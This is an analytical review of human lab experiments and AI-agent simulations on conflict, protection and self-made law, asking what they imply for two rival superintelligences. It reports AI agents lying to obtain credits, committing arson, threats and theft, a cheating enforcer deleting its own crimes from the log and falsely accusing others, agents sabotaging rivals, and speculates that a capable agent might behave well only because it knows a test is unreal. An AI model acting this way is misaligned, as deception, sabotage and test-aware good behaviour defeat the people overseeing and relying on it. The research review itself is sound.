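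Each of the three agents at some point lowered the guarding level from 80% to 70%, hoping that everyone would keep producing and earn more. Each time, between four and eight players started stealing.

Duffy and Kim take their results as support for the state. This goes a little too far, because the agent could not take anything for itself, so Locke's objection to an absolute ruler could not apply. The agent supplied a binding commitment to keep guarding when nobody was stealing, and a treaty that A and B could not break might supply the same thing. Keeping the peace also cost most of the possible earnings. By the payoff formula, ten producers who did no guarding would earn $6 each per round. The predicted outcome is 20% of that with an agent and 9% without one.

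### Six players who could see each other's weapons

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested whether people without a government would form protective associations, and whether these would bring peace. Seventy-two students at George Mason University played in groups of six for 40 minutes. Each player began with 19 to 29 units, depending on their quiz score. A unit earned money for every second it stayed in production. Players could also turn units into offence, to steal other players' productive units, or into defence. The attacker's offence and the victim's defence determined the odds of an attack succeeding, under the contest success function with the decisiveness parameter at 1. Everyone could see everyone else's holdings and talk by text.

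In half of the sessions, players could also form associations, which automatically pooled their members' defence and could also pool their offence. Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the average share of units in production. It was 27.7% with associations and 35.1% without, but with only six sessions of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that associations brought peace, and only weak evidence that they made things worse.

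Contrary to what Nozick's argument would suggest, the players also did not move steadily towards a single association. In two sessions, they settled into two rival groups for most of the time. In another, all six players joined the same group but kept robbing one another until it broke up.

However, the associations lacked much of what Friedman and Rothbard had in mind. They had no arbitrator, could not expel a member, and did nothing to stop members from attacking each other. They were closer to military alliances than to firms that settle disputes, so their failure is weak evidence about whether courts could keep the peace between agencies.

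The game came from Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson's *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), in which players could not talk. Smith and colleagues expected conversation to help. Six of their groups could talk but not form associations, yet the average efficiency of these groups did not differ significantly from that of Powell and Wilson's eight groups. Efficiency in the six groups ranged from 11.6% to 88.2%, and all eight earlier groups fell within that range.

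Talking did help when everyone agreed to a truce. Four of the twelve groups, two with associations and two without, eventually put all their units into production. In each of the four, at least one player kept urging the others to stop fighting. In one, a player supported the proposed truce by warning that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them". In the most efficient group, players returned units they had stolen. Only one theft interrupted the truce there, and the victim immediately took a unit back.

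A single holdout could prevent a pact. In one session, several players said they would accept one, but another hardly spoke and kept taking units, and the pact never took hold. The rules made refusing tempting, because a player with even one unit of offence could rob an undefended neighbour every 20 seconds without fail.

These players could all see one another's arsenals, as A and B might through an inspector, but eight of the twelve groups never reached full peace. Seeing that a rival has disarmed is less reassuring when the rival can rearm in ten seconds, as players could in this game.

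### Competing for people to protect

In *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson describe an experiment in which some players were much more powerful than others. Each of the ten sessions had twelve students. A tournament picked four of them to be "castles", and the other eight were "people", who could earn nothing without a castle. If a castle invested 2 cents in a person, that person produced 10 cents every five seconds.

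Castles could capture people and take what they produced, but they could get at most 4 cents out of each 10 this way. That left the person 0.9 cents and destroyed the rest. Both did better if the castle freed the person in return for a voluntary payment of, say, 6 cents, but a free person could move to another castle.

In half of the sessions, each castle had room for three people, so there were twelve places for eight people. In the others, each castle had room for only one, so the eight people competed for four places. In the second half of the sessions, free people kept 63% of what they produced when places were plentiful and 28% when places were scarce.

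Most castles learned to prefer payment to plunder. When places were plentiful, castles used force to collect 44% of the time in the first half and 19% in the second. The four castles could also talk privately, so they had a chance to form the kind of cartel Cowen expects. On average they took in 28 cents from the eight people together, slightly less than the 32 they could have got by capturing everyone, so there is no sign that a cartel succeeded. Half an hour may be too short to build one.

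Competition also led castles to attack each other. For 24 cents, a castle could fire a cannonball that emptied an unshielded rival's domain and gave everyone a chance to recruit the people it had held. Rogers and colleagues found much more violence when places were plentiful. This partly followed from the rules, because a castle with room for only one person had little to gain from freeing a rival's people. But A and B could have the same incentive, since competition for humans would give each more reason to attack the other.

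### Paying a rival not to fight

The bargaining theory of war predicts that rivals will find a deal if they can make binding promises and have no secrets. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) tested this with 104 students at a private American university. Pairs of players competed for a prize of 60 tokens, worth $2. Each could spend tokens on fighting, and a player's chance of winning was their share of the total spent. Neither player got the spent tokens back. In theory, each spends 15 tokens and gains 15 on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 15.

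In some sessions one player could first offer the other a payment to stay out. Accepting a binding offer ended the dispute, but a player who accepted a non-binding offer could take the money and fight anyway. Players changed partners every round for 30 rounds.

| | No offers | Non-binding offers | Binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights avoided | 0% | 14% | 68% |
| Average spending by each fighter | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
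| Tokens left for the pair, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |
| Tokens left in theory | 30 | 30 | 60 |

With no offers, players fought so hard that they wasted nearly the whole prize. Binding offers prevented most of the fights, but players still refused about a third of these offers. The average refused offer was 23 tokens, while players who went on to fight gained only 3.5 on average. Players who made low binding offers also tended to refuse the offers they received, so some may have liked to fight. Others may have preferred losing money to accepting less than half. Agent A would have neither motive, but it might refuse a low offer to get a better one next time. These players had little reason to do that because they kept changing partners.

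Players made non-binding offers more than two thirds of the time, even though a selfish recipient would always take the money and then fight. The other side stayed out of the fight in 78 of 540 rounds. About 60% of the gain came from lower spending in the fights that still took place. People seem to have treated the payment as a sign of good will, though Kimbrough and Sheremeta could not rule out other explanations, such as a single fixed budget covering both offers and fighting. A superintelligence would have little reason to respond to good will unless it valued fairness or expected to meet the other side again.

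### When the winner removes the loser

Patience helps keep the peace in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the victim of cheating survives to retaliate. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) modeled a conflict in which the loser does not survive. Two equal rivals spend resources on weapons in every period, whether they fight or share a prize. A fight destroys part of that period's prize, but the winner keeps every later prize.

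Suppose the prize is worth 100 per period, each side spends 10 on weapons, and a fight destroys half of the current prize. If the winner no longer needs weapons, the values to each side are:

| Discount factor | Share the prize for ever | Fight now at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 465 |

Fighting becomes the better choice once the discount factor exceeds about 0.71. The gain from fighting comes from no longer having to arm, so it grows with the number of periods remaining.

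In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, players chose between settling for a certain payment and fighting with an uncertain result, and a fixed chance of another round stood in for the discount factor. Players fought more often when the game was likely to continue, especially compared with a one-round game. McBride and Skaperdas contrast this with Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players cooperated more when another round was more likely. They also report that an experiment based on Fearon's model of a declining power gave results similar to theirs.

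*The Costs of Conflict* repeats McBride and Skaperdas's design and adds a version in which bigger arsenals do more damage. Players were more likely to cooperate in the added version. This result matters for A and B because their weapons might be able to destroy most of what they were fighting over.

These results may carry over to superintelligences better than most, because they don't depend on pride or a dislike of unfairness. The players had a reason to fight that A and B would also have if one could eliminate the other.

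### What the players brought with them

None of these players had actually lived without law, and the societies they came from can affect how they play. In an experiment in several countries by the economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors, participants from countries with higher levels of trust were less likely to steal at the start and put more resources into production. Those from countries with better political institutions were more willing to protect property through compulsory taxes. People in Hobbes's state of nature, or two superintelligences with no common history, might have no such habits to draw on.

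Shared habits can produce property without enforcement. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, players could specialise and trade, but they could also steal without penalty. Some groups came to respect property anyway, after players persuaded one another that everyone would gain if nobody stole. Giving players private ways to protect their goods made outcomes worse on average. Superintelligences would hardly need to be told about the gains from trade, but each would still need a reason to believe that the others would not steal.

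The small stakes probably also made peace both easier and harder. A player who trusted the wrong person lost only a few dollars, so trying a truce carried little risk. But a student who enjoyed fighting could also do it without losing much. For A and B, a failed truce or a war might be fatal.

Players in a laboratory are also still under an authority, the experimenters. Smith and colleagues told their players not to make threats in the chat, and anyone who did could lose all their earnings. The software carried out every trade as promised, and players could not physically take each other's money.

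## Experiments with societies of AI agents

Simulated agents can starve or lose everything they own, while the students in these games could lose only a few dollars. Researchers can also run the same society again with one rule changed. Early experiments used programs that learn by trial and error, and later ones have used LLM agents.

### An elected sovereign on a grid

An experiment by Long tested Hobbes's remedy on Q-learning agents, simple programs that try actions and learn which ones bring the most reward. Four agents started in the corners of a small grid and took turns moving. On its turn, an agent earned one point for each square it held. If it entered another agent's square, it earned 10 more and the square's owner lost 25. Each invasion therefore benefited the invader but reduced the two agents' combined score by 15 points.

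Ordinary Q-learning agents kept invading one another and did little better than agents that moved at random. Long gave them a discount factor of 0.99, so impatience can't explain this. Patience makes lasting peace possible, but agents that learn only from their own rewards may never reach it, because those rewards keep changing as the other agents learn.

Long then let each agent anticipate how the others would learn, and let a majority set up a sovereign that adjusted the agents' rewards. With these additions, the agents learned to cooperate. This supports Hobbes's claim that a sovereign can end such a war. It is weaker evidence that agents would invent a sovereign themselves, because Long designed it and the agents only had to vote for it.

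### Nine agents who submit to one

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put nine LLM agents in a world with limited food and land. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, an early chat model. Each began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day, an agent could farm, propose a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim could concede or resist, and the odds of resisting successfully depended on the two agents' strength. An agent that conceded became the robber's subject, and the robber was expected to protect it from others in return.

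All four runs with standard settings ended with one agent ruling the other eight, which took 21 days in one run. The table gives averages over 85 runs, most with some setting changed.

| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
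| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Robbery almost disappeared under a ruler, as Hobbes would predict, but the agents showed no sign of trusting each other more. They offered more trades but accepted only about 30% of them, compared with 33% before.

It is unclear how much of this the agents worked out for themselves. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its own subjects with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Eight submissions were enough to leave a single ruler. Subjects also had no way to resist their ruler, so part of the fall in resistance follows directly from the rules.

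The prompts told each agent that it was self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained it, and that it should rob others if it ran short of food. They also told a victim to compare its desire for glory with its chance of winning, and to concede only after losing to the same robber many times. Given these instructions, it isn't surprising that the agents fought first and surrendered later. Hunger can't have caused most of the early robbery, because a farmer with 10 units of land harvested an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what it ate.

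Dai and colleagues tested how much their settings affected the outcome. The prompts gave each agent's aggressiveness and greed as numbers. Changing these numbers made little difference, as did using 5 or 15 agents instead of 9. Memory mattered much more. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only the previous day, they took more than 90 days on average to settle on a ruler. This fits the prompts, since an agent can't submit because of defeats it has forgotten.

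Another setting limits how far a model's responses may differ from its most likely one. When this limit was fairly strict, the agents only robbed and resisted, so nobody submitted to anyone. The political outcome therefore depended on a technical setting with no counterpart in Hobbes's theory.

GPT-3.5's training may also have contributed, since it almost certainly included many summaries of Hobbes, and the model might simply have continued the story they tell. Researchers could test this by letting subjects leave their rulers, as Icelandic farmers could leave their chieftains, and seeing whether a single ruler still emerged.

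### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) gave its agents far more to do. It simulated five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each town had more than 40 places to visit, and its agents had over 120 tools, including ones for writing blogs and burning down buildings. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Akkil and colleagues chose these models partly because they were cheap to run, and much stronger models have since come out.

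Agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. They needed credits to recharge, and earned them mainly by persuading other agents to vote them a grant. The prompts described violence and theft as crimes, but nobody enforced the rules against them. The agents could pass a law or amend the constitution if 70% of them voted for it.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town |
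|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, but these figures come from one representative run of each. They report that the overall pattern was the same in every run but the exact numbers varied, so small differences in the table mean little.

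Peace and survival did not go together. The Gemini agents committed crimes throughout, and all ten lived. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely harmed one another, but they never cast a vote and all of them died. Even in the Grok town, where all ten died within four days, violence may not have been the cause. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which describes a later rebuild of the simulation, also examines the original logs and finds that the deaths seem to have come from lack of energy. Some agents died while they still had the credits to recharge. A superintelligence would hardly make that mistake, so we can learn little from these collapses about what lawlessness would do to A and B.

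The Claude agents came closest to law without a sovereign. On the first day they passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. They committed no crimes, although nobody would have punished them. But 98% of their votes supported the proposal, even though their prompts told them to be critical. Ten copies of one model, with different jobs but the same training, may agree much more easily than agents that want different things.

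The Claude agents also lied. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the town's records and found 18 in which a Claude agent asked others for credits and falsely said it had none. No other town had as many confirmed lies. The agents evidently followed the rules against violence and theft more reliably than they told the truth.

The mixed town is a better model of A and B, because its agents had been trained by different companies. They cast more votes than the agents in any other town, but only around 55% of those votes were in favour. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. One of them, Flora, repeatedly set fire to buildings. After Flora had twice burned the home of a Claude agent called Kade, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The agent with Kade's role in the all-Claude town committed no crimes. Since no court would act, Kade judged its own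 case, as Locke thought people in a state of nature would.

Grok agents committed far fewer crimes in the mixed town than in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents' better-behaved neighbours restrained them. The assignment of roles may also explain part of the difference. One role, Anchor, came with instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations". A Grok agent had this role in the Grok town, but a Gemini agent had it in the mixed town.

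### Preventing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what would happen if someone enforced the rules. Their version of the town had ten agents, all on a newer Grok model, and ran for two or three simulated days. They conducted four studies, totaling 79 runs, and registered their hypotheses and methods before each study's main runs. Two of the three authors designed CoordX, the record system the studies tested, and all three designed the language for writing its rules. They therefore had an interest in the results, although they reported every run and published their code and data.

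In one version, the software blocked any action on a list of crimes. Over eight runs in the first two studies, it stopped 124 attempts and no crimes took place. One of the eight towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of those runs, the agents used up their allowance of threats and began punching one another instead. A list of forbidden actions would be much harder to write for a superintelligence, which might find harmful actions that nobody had thought of.

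Punishment worked less well. In the second study, five runs without enforcement had 191 crimes in total. Two sets of five runs with punishment had 267 and 260. But an agent had to go to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let agents report from anywhere:

| Evidence for a report | Crimes | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 154 | 50 | 42% |
| A signed record of every action | 118 | 39 | 92% |

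The signed record made crimes much easier to prove, and there were fewer crimes with it. The third study had no runs without punishment, so it can't show whether punishment reduced crime. The prompts also told agents in the second group that a reported crime would always be proven, and this warning may have had as much effect as the record itself.

Anchor, the agent whose role called for conflict, committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. After a punishment, the culprit typically committed its next crime within about an hour of simulated time. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

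A rough calculation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggests that even a purely calculating agent would have continued committing crimes. An agent gained 80 units of influence by threatening another, and influence raised its pay. The penalty for an upheld report was 210. Since other agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, the penalty itself would have had to be more than about 240 with the record, or about 500 with witnesses. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a large enough punishment would deter a rational offender.

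But Anchor probably wasn't calculating this way. Removing the benefits of influence made no clear difference to the amount of crime, and in its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it was looking for. Fines don't deter an offender that cares little about what it loses. A superintelligence that wants energy to compute pi would care about losing energy, so threats might work better on it than on Anchor, if someone were strong enough to carry them out. An agent that valued conflict or harm for its own sake would be more like Anchor.

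### When the enforcer cheats

The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. One organisation, whose four agents included Anchor, ran a central computer that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In some runs this organisation was honest. In others it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and made false accusations against the other organisations' agents.

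Other runs had no central host. Each organisation kept its own copy of a shared record and checked every action. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the acting agent's accepted it, so no organisation could approve its own agents' crimes.

| Who enforced the rules | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
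| Shared record, nobody cheating | 0 | None made |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The cheating host rejected all 42 complaints about its agents. An honest host kept the peace as well as the shared record did, but the other organisations had no way to make sure that a host was honest.

The table mostly shows that the software worked as designed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote the cheats in advance and list these outcomes as checks they expected to pass. They were less sure how the agents would react. The victims neither stopped making reports nor struck back, although the researchers had expected one or the other. The two honest organisations' agents made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents.

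In Weingast's theory, limits on a ruler last only if his subjects resist together, and these agents didn't try to. They had only two days, and they still read in their prompts that the record would prove any crime they reported. Superintelligences would very likely notice the fraud, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

The study left out some obvious ways to cheat. The cheating organisation never refused the other organisations' lawful actions, although the rule for the shared record would have let it block everything they did by refusing. With only two agents, the rule would give each a veto over everything the other did. A and B might accept this for launching weapons, but probably not for every calculation. The study also never had two organisations cheat together. The third could still have shown that its agent never signed the crime, but there would have been no other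 honest organisation to convince.

The shared record also relied on the simulation's software, which carried out only the actions that the organisations had accepted and which the agents couldn't attack. Outside the simulation, A could fire a weapon at B without entering anything in a record. To get the same protection, A and B would have to build weapons that physically couldn't work without both agents' approval, and each would have to be confident that the other had no other kind of weapon.

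### Laws that agents write for themselves

The experimenters set the rules against crime in these towns. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own laws as short computer programs. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needed 7 fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. The fish left in the lake doubled after each round, up to the lake's capacity.

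After fishing, the agents talked and proposed laws. Software tested each proposal and, if a majority voted for it, enforced it from then on. A law could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member. For comparison, other groups could talk but not make laws. Rehm used eight models and ran each combination 40 times.

| Fish the lake could hold in the end | Catch it could sustain | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
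|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The five agents together needed 35 fish a round. When the lake could supply more than that, making laws raised the group's chance of avoiding starvation by 22.5 percentage points. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but Rehm made six such comparisons, and it is not significant after correcting for them (p = 0.21), so the benefit is plausible but not established. These figures count a group as a success even if it expelled some members, as long as nobody else starved.

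In the end the poorest lake could feed only four agents. The agents often proposed to expel someone, then voted the proposal down. Across all three lakes, a law passed only 1.6% of the time if its test run named someone it would expel. On the poorest lake, the agents facing expulsion voted for these laws 6% of the time, but those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time, so self-interest can't fully explain the rejections.

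Rehm then varied when one expulsion law from an earlier run would take effect. The law got 8% of votes when it expelled a named agent at once, and 55% when it would expel someone only in a later round and the ballot didn't name anyone. Most of the voters knew what they were approving, since two thirds mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

The agents were much more willing to accept a general rule than an order against a particular agent, which fits one requirement of the rule of law, that rules be general and made in advance. But support for the delayed law fell to 33% when the ballot showed whom it would expel. Most of the drop came from the agents who learned they would be expelled. Superintelligences could often predict whom a general rule would hurt without being told, so they might find general rules no easier to agree on than orders against particular agents.

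The agents' willingness to make sacrifices also depended heavily on the prompt. On the poorest lake, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a short note about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which the law provided. That note lowered support for expelling another agent by 28 points, while a note saying that the agent would die lowered it by only 10. The models may have learned this regard for fair procedure from human writing. If so, superintelligences trained differently might lack it.

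Giving the group a shared fund at the start helped more than giving it the power to make laws. With 100 units in the fund, 11 of 40 groups on the poorest lake avoided starvation, and ten of those 11 kept all five members. When the agents could reason longer, 11 groups also avoided starvation, but all of them had removed someone. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, 6 of 40 groups succeeded, too few to be clearly better than the single success under majority voting.

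The agents on the rich lake lost little under a limit of 7 fish each, because 7 was all they needed. A and B would also need very little energy to survive, but that alone may not put them in the same position. An agent that wanted as many fish as possible would lose something under any limit on its catch, and would accept one only if it gained more from the limits on everyone else.

### Agents with different owners

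These societies all ran on software that one group of researchers controlled. Evidence from agents working in the real world for owners who didn't trust one another would be more convincing. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no full society of AI agents exists yet. By their definition, it would need a large population of agents that stay in contact, have their own objectives, share rules and can decide for themselves.

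The systems Lee and colleagues discuss in their review include Moltbook, a social network on which large numbers of AI agents post, comment and vote. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agent there decided what to write or was following its user's instructions. The review contains no example of deployed agents with different owners making laws for one another or enforcing them, as medieval Icelanders and the merchants of Bruges did.

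Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise two slightly more relevant experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In one, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods on behalf of 69 employees, and made 186 deals. Employees with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. This is a bad sign for humans who might have to rely on AI lawyers in a legal system run by superintelligences.

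The other experiment set agents against each other in a turf war. Some agents proposed and ran a performance contest, and the losers stood down. This settled the dispute by a rule instead of by force, but the eventual winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. The outcome of these conflicts depended strongly on which generation of Claude the agents used. Anthropic's study also found that some agents with incompatible goals went as far as sabotage.

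### From these agents to superintelligences

In all of the simulations, the software was a kind of sovereign that no agent could defeat. It determined who owned what, counted the votes and carried out every trade. The experiments can therefore show which rules agents choose or obey when something else settles these facts. A and B would have to settle them themselves, possibly while trying to deceive each other.

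The differences between AI models may be more informative. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, all the agents had the same constitution, roles and tools, but the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed crimes every day. If superintelligences varied this much, whether they lived under law might depend partly on what their training led them to value. Most of the bargaining models leave this out because they assume each side cares only about its share.

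However, the temptations in these towns were small, since a thief could take at most 10 credits. An agent that wouldn't steal 10 credits might still break the law to gain half a star system. Researchers could simulate larger prizes, but a very capable agent might realise that the prizes weren't real and behave well for that reason.
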